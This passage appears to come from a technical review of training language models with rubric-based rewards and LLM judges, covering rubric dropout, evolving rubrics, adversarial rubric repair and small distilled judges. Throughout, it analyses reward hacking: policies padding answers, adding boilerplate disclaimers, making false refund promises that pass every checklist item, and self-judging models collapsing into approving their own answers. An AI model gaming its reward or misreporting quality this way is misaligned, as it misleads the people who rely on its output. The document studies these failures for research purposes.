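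Even perfect splitting would remove only the 36% of false credits that involve compound items. The judge could still infer an apology that isn't there or accept a sentence because it is on roughly the right subject. Splitting can also hide problems that are visible only in the whole answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that broke an answer into separate claims with judges that assessed it as a whole. On two datasets where the correct label depended on completeness, every judge did better with the whole answer. That experiment split answers, not rubric items, and the result was reversed on a small set with looser labels. Still, splitting may cause similar problems when judging tone. A letter can admit the fault, express regret and promise a refund, each in a separate sentence that passes, and still sound legalistic.

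### Changing the items from step to step

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but count only part of it at each step. They believe that much of the exploitation comes from fixed, generic items such as "uses clear language". The same item appears in many rubrics, so a shortcut that satisfies it earns a reward on all those prompts, at every step. Their method, *Rubric Dropout*, excludes a random 30% or 50% of the items from the reward at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining items, which keeps their rewards comparable. At least three items always remain, so the shop's list of five could lose two at most.

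Dropping half the items raised the stronger judge's average score for Qwen3-8B between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hard part of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

Dropping a random share f of the items multiplies every answer's average advantage by 1 − f before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their proportions stay the same. An answer that owes its advantage to an item the judge wrongly credited therefore still benefits on average. Dropout only makes its reward more erratic, because the advantage disappears whenever that item is missing, and this may slow the policy's progress towards that answer. An answer that is better on many items loses less when one of them is dropped.

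The gains were smallest on HealthBench's communication items, where they would matter most for soft constraints. With half the items dropped, the stronger judge's pass rate there rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%. *RubricArmor* (2026) complements dropout by repairing defective rubrics before training, which reduces how much dropout has to correct.

### Stopping when the policy stops improving

If the judge's score can't show when training has begun to do harm, something else has to. The *self-internalization gap* of Mahmoud and colleagues needs no judge at all. At each checkpoint, the current policy receives a prompt x together with its rubric C and writes ten answers. The same policy then assigns a probability to each answer twice, once with the rubric in view and once without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

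Δ = average of [ ℓ(answer | x) − ℓ(answer | x, C) ]

over all the answers to 300 prompts. It is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, which means that the rubric makes a typical token about one and a half times as likely. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. If it learns instead to write answers that only a weak judge would accept, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

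The gap behaved this way in all four runs. It closed steadily with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it peaked midway through training and then levelled off or reversed. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no indication that training should stop earlier.

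The researchers checked two other possible explanations for why the gap closed. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high, which suggests the gap didn't close because those answers were getting worse. Longer, more formulaic answers also seem unlikely to explain it, because answers grew most with the weak judge, and the gap stopped closing there. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge, compared with 2.8 times with the strong one.

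Stopping where the gap peaked had little practical benefit in these runs. For three sizes of policy trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, it gave up at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward from the training judge gave up between 0.45% and 1.81%. Early stopping would matter more in a run like Yang and colleagues' on science, with its 21-point decline, but nobody has tested the gap there. It also can't raise a policy above the best point it reaches in training with a weak judge, which on HealthBench was below what training with the strong judge achieved.

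Soft constraints pose a more basic difficulty, because the gap compares a policy that sees the criteria with one that doesn't. RECAST and VerInstruct already put the constraints in the prompt, so the two conditions would be almost identical and the gap would be close to zero from the start. A developer could delete "apologetic in tone" from one copy of the prompt, but would then be measuring whether the policy apologises without being asked. The measure suits hidden criteria, such as the items in RLCF's checklists that the user never stated.

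The same difference is a reason to expect less exploitation when the constraints are in the prompt. Before training, the panel gave the medical policy 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the criteria, but without the rubric it had to guess what they were, and a judge that accepts near misses rewards wrong guesses. A policy that reads "free of blame" in its prompt can much more easily earn the reward by meeting the constraint. It is unknown whether this outweighs judges' weakness at assessing tone, because no comparable experiment has tracked false credit on soft constraints during training.

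## When the checklist is met and the answer is worse

The shop's model might write this reply: "We are sorry that your new router has stopped working and left you without a connection. We have sent a full refund to your card today, and you can keep the router." The reply is under 120 words, contains "refund", apologises, blames nobody and needs no technical knowledge. The judge's verdicts are all correct, and the reply earns the full reward. But the shop repairs faulty routers and gives a refund only if the repair fails, so it will have to either break the promise in the reply or pay for it.

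A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the judge made no mistake. The checklist has no item about what the shop actually offers.

If honest and false letters earned the same reward, GRPO would not favor either. The omission becomes dangerous when the flaw makes a listed item easier to meet. An honest letter has to explain the repair terms, so it might fail the clarity item 30% of the time, while a simple false promise of a refund might fail it only 5% of the time. Under RECAST's mean, honest letters would then earn 0.94 on average and false ones 0.99, so training would push the policy toward promising refunds.

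### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in the medical run that used their strong training judge. Their panel of three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

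Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 of the prompts. On 304 of these (70%), the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it. The opposite happened on only eight. Since the panel applied the rubric itself, the training judge's errors can't explain the conflict.

The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where the panel reversed its preference in the same way on 33% of prompts. The table shows the average ratings the panel gave without a rubric, from 1 to 7.

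| | Medical prompts: original | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

But the judges without a rubric had instructions that could put longer answers at a disadvantage. They were told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. They also scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving 7 for none, 5 for one or two and 1 for five or more. A longer answer could therefore lose points even if each of its sentences was as reliable as before. No doctors or patients compared the answers, since the experts who had tested the panel only marked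 rubric items.

The disagreement might have been smaller with different instructions. The direction of the disagreement is harder to dismiss, because each of the three models separately preferred the original answers, and the trained policy's answers had become much longer.

The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge. It dropped by about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge.

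### Why lists of required content favour long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 12,956 items in 500 of their rubrics, about 26 per prompt, by what the judge must check. *Presence* items, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that weight was on items that require a specific statement. *Absence* items, which require an answer to avoid errors or unwanted content, made up only 8.6%.

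An extra sentence can turn a failed presence item into a pass and rarely does the reverse, but on absence items it can only lower the score. Before training, the policy's answers met 27.6% of the presence items by weight and 51.6% of the absence items. Out of 100 points, a typical answer therefore had about 65 left to gain by adding content and only about 4 to lose. Covering as many topics as possible was also a good way to meet items the policy wasn't shown.

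After training, the answers met 42.5% of the presence items and 49.6% of the absence items. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. But the safety rating the panel gave without the rubric fell slightly, which suggests that many of these disclaimers were boilerplate.

The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. Answers that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). So the policy probably made more errors because it made more claims. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric to confirm the cause.

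The shop's checklist is less exposed to this problem because only two of its five items, the apology and the word "refund", require content. The 120-word limit also stops the policy from adding more and more, though a false promise still fits easily within it.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

If nobody can foresee every omission, the rubric could change as new faults appear. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, describe a way to do this called *reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics*. Their team, which included researchers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. The method works as follows:

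1. Before training, a program searches the web for each prompt. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes an initial rubric, which stays in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy writes a group of answers. GPT-4.1 reads them together with the policy's searches and the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 proposes up to five new items. Positive items reward a strength that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative items penalise a fault. It can also propose nothing.
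4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer on each item as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy. Negative items have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the reward.
5. The program deletes any added item on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The last step saves computation by removing items that can't affect the advantages. But a high standard deviation can also come from an inconsistent judge. If the verdicts on "be engaging" are random, about half the answers pass, so the item ranks near the top. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight to items on which the answers differ. Late in training, it scored 27.0% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. That was a single run of a different algorithm, so it's only a reason for caution.

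Evolving rubrics had a modest effect in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Removing them but keeping the initial rubrics lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened during training. In a small demonstration, they trained a model on one prompt, a request for a survey paper, with a single rubric item requiring the first paper on the subject. The model sometimes answered with Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and added a penalty, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric.

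The method can catch a fault nobody expected this way, if the model writing the items identifies it as a fault. A model comparing the shop's letters would find that some promise an immediate refund and others offer a repair. Without the shop's refund policy, it might well treat the refund promise as a strength and add an item that rewards it.

The first step of the algorithm suggests a remedy. Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics after 500 training steps and found that those based on a web search gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for those that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. The gain is small, but retrieved information should matter more in the shop's case, because a model can't recall a refund policy that wasn't in its training data.

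### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, meant to find omissions in a rubric before the policy exploits them. One model writes a rubric, and an attacker tries to write a bad answer that meets every item. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

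An attack succeeds if the answer earns the full reward and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one item and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

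The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. RubricArmor's gains were between 12 and 13.5 points on knowledge, reasoning and one of the two mathematics sets, but only about four on the two sets of chat prompts, which are closest to the shop's letters.

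It was essential that the attacker write out the bad answers. When it only described possible defects, the average was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 items instead of 4.4 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better items rather than more of them.

They then trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. The next table gives each policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

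| Policy | Before training | Directly written rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

RubricArmor had the best result on 13 of 15 measures across the three policies, though its lead was sometimes negligible, as for Qwen3 4B here. These win rates bear on the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the AlpacaEval judge picks the better answer overall and the length adjustment removes much of the advantage of longer answers.

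Even the directly written rubrics improved all three policies on this measure, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse according to a judge who can't see it. The rubrics here were probably much shorter than the 26-item medical ones, and the prompts were more ordinary, but no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

RubricArmor depends on its quality judge just as evolving rubrics depend on the model that writes them. An attacker could easily produce the letter with the false refund, and the quality judge would confirm the defect only if it had access to the shop's policy.

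### Dropping items and adding penalties

Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* leaves random items out of the reward at each step, but it can't supply a missing item. The shop's full list omits the refund policy, so every subset does too. The method may still help indirectly, by reducing the reward for filling an answer with material for generic items. Late in ordinary training on science prompts, every answer ran to the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

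Across policies of three sizes, the better of the two dropout rates (30% and 50%) raised the stronger judge's late-training score by 1.7 to 3.0 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 3.4 to 7.0 on ResearchQA. These gains are somewhat overstated because the better rate was chosen after seeing the results. Dropping 60% of the items lowered the HealthBench score by half a point, perhaps because too few remained to cover the answer.

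The stronger judge used the benchmarks' own rubrics, which can include criteria the training rubrics left out. The results are therefore some evidence of broader improvement, but they don't show what a judge without a rubric would prefer.

A variant called *block dropout* deals with items that repeat one another. If two items both reward a clear layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups similar items and drops each group as a unit, which improved the stronger judge's scores further at every model size.

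Negative items can cover a fault that a checklist is known to miss. He et al. added items to discourage reward hacking. When they removed these items from the training data, the policy produced overlong answers and irrelevant material to mislead the judge. With the items in place, the answers were more coherent and relevant. He et al. report this only as an observation with an example, so the size of the effect is unknown.

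For the shop, the missing item might be "promises nothing that the attached refund policy doesn't allow". If the reward were the equally weighted mean of six items, the letter with the false promise would score 0.83, the same as an honest letter with one unexplained technical word. A false promise harms the shop more than an unexplained word does, so it should cancel the whole reward, as an error in a legal notice should. The list also needs items that ask for content, because an empty reply would pass the items that forbid false promises and blame.

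### An overall score beside the checklist

All these remedies still require a person or model to put the fault into words, which an overall quality score does not. A judge reading the whole answer might object to padding, repetition or a strange promise that no checklist item mentions, as the panel did when it worked without the rubric.

Using such scores as rewards has produced mixed results. In Shao and colleagues' comparison of fixed rubrics, training on one general score moved the average only from 54.7 to 54.8. Performance rose on a benchmark that gives credit for citations, which the training also rewarded separately, and fell on the other three. That run did not combine the general score with a checklist. When Pyatkin and colleagues combined a general reward model with code checks, the answers improved but most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

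An overall score also brings back the vague judgement that the checklist was meant to replace, and the policy can learn to raise that score in ways nobody has listed. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this vagueness by giving their panel definitions of five dimensions and instructions to count false claims, which amount to a short general rubric. They also never used the panel's scores as the reward, so the policy could not learn to exploit them.

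That second role may suit an overall judge better. A developer could keep the checklist as the reward, occasionally run the comparison with and without it, and read the answers where the two verdicts conflict. If the cause is padding, the developer can add a checklist item against it. The judge would need the refund policy for this too, or it might prefer the letter that gives the customer everything.

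## The cost of judging and smaller judges

A code check takes almost no compute, but a judge has to process every answer the policy generates, and a reasoning judge is especially slow. When Peng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with VERIF, QwQ-32B occupied eight H800 GPUs and took about 180 seconds to judge each batch, roughly 80% of the time for a training step.

Their batches were small, with 32 prompts and 16 answers to each, and the judge received one call per answer, or 512 calls per step. RECAST's settings are far more demanding. Guo, Liu and colleagues give a batch size of 512, sample 16 answers per prompt and ask about each soft constraint separately, with 8.6 soft constraints in an average prompt. If the 512 counts prompts, the load is

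512 × 16 × 8.6 ≈ 70,000 verdicts per step, or 14 million over 200 steps

If it counts answers, both totals are 16 times smaller. With one call per answer, as in VERIF, the larger batch would need 8,192 calls per step. At the speed of Peng and colleagues' eight GPUs, those calls would take 48 minutes per step, or almost a week for 200 steps.

### What a single call loses

Asking the judge about all the soft constraints at once takes fewer calls than asking about each one separately, but it makes the judge less accurate. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 CFBench examples with soft constraints. Three language-processing researchers had labelled the answers, and a fourth settled serious disagreements.

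| Judge | All constraints at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 75.8 |

Zeng and colleagues use these percentages to measure agreement with people and call them "reward precision," a term they don't define. They found that judges tend to miss violations when assessing several constraints together. All four judges did better with separate questions, though the sample is small.

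The policy also benefits when the judge gives a separate verdict on each constraint. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with QwQ-32B as the judge. The trained model scored 51.1 on FollowBench with separate verdicts and 45.8 with a single verdict on the whole answer. The single verdict also removes partial credit, so its lower accuracy may explain only part of the gap.

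Judging each constraint separately needn't take much longer. For five answers with five constraints each, QwQ-32B took 37.1 seconds to judge the constraints separately and 35.7 seconds to judge each answer as a whole. The separate calls probably ran in parallel on hardware with spare capacity, which wouldn't be available with a large training batch. Making one call per answer and asking for a list of verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did in *IF-RewardBench*, uses less compute than separate calls. It keeps the partial credit, though the judge may still overlook violations.

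### Distilling a large judge into a small one

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output. Peng and colleagues used it to replace QwQ-32B with IF-Verifier-7B, a judge with 7 billion parameters. They collected prompts from WildChat and other sources, had one of six models answer each prompt, and asked QwQ-32B to check the answer step by step. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 130,000 of these examples, so that it learned QwQ-32B's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

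The table shows how the fine-tuned Tülu 3 performed after training with each judge.

| Judge | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench, average share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 |
| The 7B model before distillation | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 |

IF-Verifier-7B preserved 72–91% of the large judge's gain on the first three tests and all of it on FollowBench. The same small model without distillation produced no gain on FollowBench, which has the most soft constraints of these tests. The rewards it gave started higher and grew less, which suggests that it accepted too many responses from the beginning.

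The small judge runs on one GPU and takes about 120 seconds per batch. This cuts GPU time for judging twelvefold, but training gets only about a quarter faster if the rest of the step is unchanged. Training the small judge also requires 130,000 verdicts from QwQ-32B, which equal about 254 steps of judging at 512 calls per step. Peng and colleagues usually found their best checkpoint within 200 steps, so distillation takes more GPU time than it saves in one run of that size, but it saves time over repeated or larger runs. At RECAST's higher estimate of calls per step, a run would use 130,000 verdicts in less than two steps.

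### TinyJudge's specialists

Zeng and colleagues use even smaller judges, each handling one kind of soft constraint. To choose the kinds, they divided VerInstruct's soft constraints into seven categories and trained a policy on each. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 44 on CFBench. Training on structure or style raised this to 50 and training on meaning to 49, while the other four categories gave 45–47. Training on all seven together gave only 47, so they kept the best three.

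For each category of soft constraint, Gemini 3 Pro added a constraint to existing prompts, several smaller models answered them, and Gemini labeled whether each answer met the constraint. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B on each category's labels. These specialist judges give their verdicts without reasoning first. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the average of the code checks plus the average of the specialists' verdicts.

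The next table gives the time for 100 training steps and for judging one answer.

| Source of the reward | Training time (hours) | Time per answer (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks only | 6.9 | 32 |
| Code and 0.6B specialists | 8.1 | 69 |
| Code and 4B specialists | 7.5 | 59 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-32B | 11.8 | 108 |
| Code and Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 302 |
| Code and Qwen3-32B | 23.4 | 360 |

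The 0.6B specialists' claimed threefold speed-up is relative to Qwen3-32B. They are only about one and a half times as fast as Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length. Qwen3-8B is a quarter of the size of Qwen3-32B but takes nearly as long, so most of the time is probably spent on the judge's reasoning. The hours don't include collecting Gemini's labels or training the specialists.

Training with the specialists raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on five benchmarks from 51.6 to 61.5. With Qwen3-32B judging the same three kinds of constraint, the average rose to 57.3. The specialists' lead was only 1.1 points on FollowBench and 5 on CFBench, the two benchmarks with soft constraints. It was largest on Multi-IF, at 7.8 points, though Multi-IF tests hard constraints, which code checked in both runs. More consistent verdicts on soft constraints may have made the code-checked part of the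 reward easier to learn from.

The 12-point gain in reward precision reported in the abstract comes from the 4B specialists, although the abstract describes specialists of about 0.6 billion parameters. On held-out examples, the 4B specialists scored 91.3%, the 0.6B ones 85.2% and Qwen3-32B 79.5%. Gemini 3 Pro was the specialists' teacher and also supplied the correct answers for this test, so the test measures how well they copy Gemini. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to judge about 40% of broken constraints as satisfied, and the specialists would learn those mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that each new kind of constraint needs a new specialist.

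### Did the large judge cause reward hacking?

Zeng and colleagues argue that a large judge can harm training as well as slow it down. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on only VerInstruct's hard constraints, one on only its soft constraints with Qwen3-32B as judge, and one on both. The soft-only model earned higher rewards during training than the hard-only model but scored lower on IFEval (77.8 against 80.8) and CFBench (47 against 49). They conclude that the soft-only model had learned to exploit the judge.

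The evidence for this is weak. The two rewards came from different constraints and checkers, so the soft constraints may have been easier to meet. The soft-only model still improved on its starting scores of 72.5 and 44, even though it had not been trained on IFEval's hard constraints. Showing that the judge gave false credit would require another judge to check the same answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel.

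More worryingly, the large judge added little. Across Zeng and colleagues' four starting models, training on both kinds of constraint instead of hard ones alone raised CFBench scores by 0 to 3 points and changed FollowBench scores by less than 0.2. Peng and colleagues had found that adding a judge to code checks raised CFBench scores by 13 points in their preprint and 10 in the published version, but their model had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues started from finished instruction-following models, which may already have met most of the soft constraints the judge could assess.

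### Getting the labels from the prompt

Ren and colleagues train a small judge without another judge's verdicts, using a method they first described in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025). GPT-4o writes constraints for a set of prompts, and a program adds them to each prompt one at a time. A model answers each version of the prompt, and the constraints in that version determine the answer's labels.

Suppose the shop's first prompt asks for an apologetic reply and the second for one that is apologetic and free of blame. For the constraint "free of blame", the answer to the second prompt becomes a positive example and the answer to the first a negative one. If oₖ is the answer written with the first k constraints and cₖ is the constraint added last, the classifier f minimises

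L = −Σ [ log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ)) ]

where f(o, c) is its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that answer o meets constraint c. If it gives the positive example 0.9 and the negative one 0.2, the pair adds 0.33 to the loss. If it can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, the pair adds 1.39.

The classifier produces this probability without writing any text. The policy's reward is the average of the probabilities for soft constraints and the 0 or 1 scores from code checks for hard ones. Replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 71.7 to 69.9 and its FollowBench score from 49.1 to 47.1, so the graded reward seems to help a little.

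The labels are correct only if adding a constraint changes whether the answer meets it. The 2025 paper states that the earlier answer does not meet the new constraint. The 2026 version claims only that the later answer meets it better, but its loss still labels the earlier answer a failure.

An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose the classifier detects without error whether an answer meets a constraint, and nothing else distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. The last two columns give the probabilities it would learn.

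| Constraint | Met when requested | Met when not requested | Learned probability if met | Learned probability if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write as a sea captain" | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Free of blame" | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| A joke the model can seldom write | 20% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Most replies to customers don't blame them, whether or not the prompt forbids it, so most of the negative examples for "free of blame" have the wrong label. The classifier still scores the blameless reply higher, but by 0.20 instead of 0.80, so in an average over constraints, avoiding blame would count only a quarter as much as sounding like a sea captain. If requesting a constraint doesn't make the model more likely to meet it, the classifier learns nothing useful from the labels.

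The classifier also receives only the answer and the constraint, according to Ren and colleagues' description of its training data. It therefore can't distinguish an apology for the broken router from an apology for something the customer never mentioned.

### How well the classifier works

Three students ranked the answers in 50 groups, each with one to five constraints added one at a time. Their ranking closely matched the order in which the constraints had been added, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94. This supports the assumption for GPT-4o's constraints, many of which specify a role, an audience or an author's style. But the students ranked whole answers and did not check the individual labels. In another test, replacing the automatic labels with human ones raised the classifier's accuracy only from 85.3% to 86.1%.

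The trained classifier agrees with people less than its training labels do. On groups with five constraints, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with human rankings, compared with 0.75 for QwQ-32B judging each constraint. These correlations correspond to putting about 81% and 87% of pairs in the same order as people did.

Ren and colleagues then used each judge to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

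| Source of the soft-constraint reward | IFEval, loose | CFBench | FollowBench, all met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole answer | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Their classifier | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The classifier comes close to the best large judge on IFEval and FollowBench, but on CFBench it yields an improvement of only six points, compared with the large judge's ten. The claim that it matches QwQ-32B is therefore too generous, though the result is impressive for a judge that is over 100 times faster. All eight models that Ren and colleagues trained with their method improved on these three benchmarks. They report no run with code checks alone, so we don't know how much of the gains came from the classifier.

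IF-Verifier-7B did not improve FollowBench scores in this experiment, although it had matched QwQ-32B on that benchmark in Peng and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different policies, prompts and scoring rules. If IF-Verifier-7B gave a single verdict for all the soft constraints, as VERIF's judges do, its reward also lacked the partial credit that the classifier gave.

### When the policy judges itself

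A developer could also avoid a separate judge by having the policy assess its own answers. Dash and colleagues tried this in *Soft-SVeRL* with Command R7B. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps while its reward rose.

The reward can rise because the policy writes better letters or because it becomes more willing to answer "yes" when it checks them. If a letter meets four of five constraints and the policy starts to accept its accusing sentence as free of blame, the same letter earns 1 instead of 0.8. Dash and colleagues call the end state *always-yes collapse*. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the judge, the policy's score hardly changed, so a weak judge alone was not enough to cause the decline.

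Dash and colleagues added three safeguards:

- The model votes several times on each checklist item, and the item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "yes".
- The model also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. An answer becomes a positive example for an item if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% were.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one item.

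The penalty can fall on correct votes. If a letter is apologetic but unclear, correct "yes" votes for the apology are penalized because the letter fails on clarity. This may be why a lighter penalty worked better. The labels on recent answers can also be wrong, because a mistake that the model makes in nearly every vote becomes a training label. Only the examples with known labels can correct it.

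| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Known labels, three votes, heavy penalty | 74.8 |
| Known labels, three votes, light penalty | 75.6 |
| The same with recent answers | 76.3 |
| The same with recent answers and eight votes | 77.0 |

The best version gained 3.1 points, or about 17 of IFEval's prompts. With outside judges and the same source of checklists, the policy reached 82.4 (GPT-OSS-20B) and 84.0 (GPT-OSS-120B), but those runs lasted 200 steps. Dash and colleagues warn against directly comparing runs of different lengths, so the true gap could be smaller than the measured five to seven points. Voting eight times on every item also uses up part of the saving from not running a second model. The experiments covered only hard constraints. For a soft constraint such as tone, people or another judge would have to supply the known labels.

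### Comparing the options

The times in seconds below are for judging five answers with five constraints each, and the correlations are with human rankings of such answers. TinyJudge's figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Option | Cost | Accuracy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 37.1 s | 0.75 correlation | Slow, and the number of verdicts grows with the list |
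| QwQ-32B, whole answer | 35.7 s | 0.73 correlation | Overlooks violations and gives no partial credit |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 7.4 s, after 130,000 verdicts from QwQ-32B | 0.61 correlation | Can copy QwQ-32B's errors |
| TinyJudge's specialists | 59–81 ms per answer, after labelling by Gemini | 85–91% agreement with Gemini | Cover three kinds of constraint and can copy Gemini's errors |
| Ren and colleagues' classifier | 0.3 s, with no verdicts from another judge | 0.61 correlation | Weak on constraints the model meets unasked |
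| The policy itself | No second model, but several votes per item and some known labels | Not reported | Approves its own bad answers |

A distilled judge seems the safest way for the shop to save money, because Ren and colleagues' labels are likely to fail on constraints like "free of blame". If the shop only wanted to keep answers sensible while training on hard constraints, it could use Yoon and colleagues' CALIF, which needs no judge.

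These accuracy figures all come from answers that ordinary models wrote, but a policy in training can start to write different kinds of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues saw false credit grow when a weak judge supplied the reward, and nobody has tracked it with any of these small judges. A developer could have the large judge recheck one batch in every 20 and add its corrections to the small judge's training data. This would take 5% of the calls needed for the large judge to score every batch.
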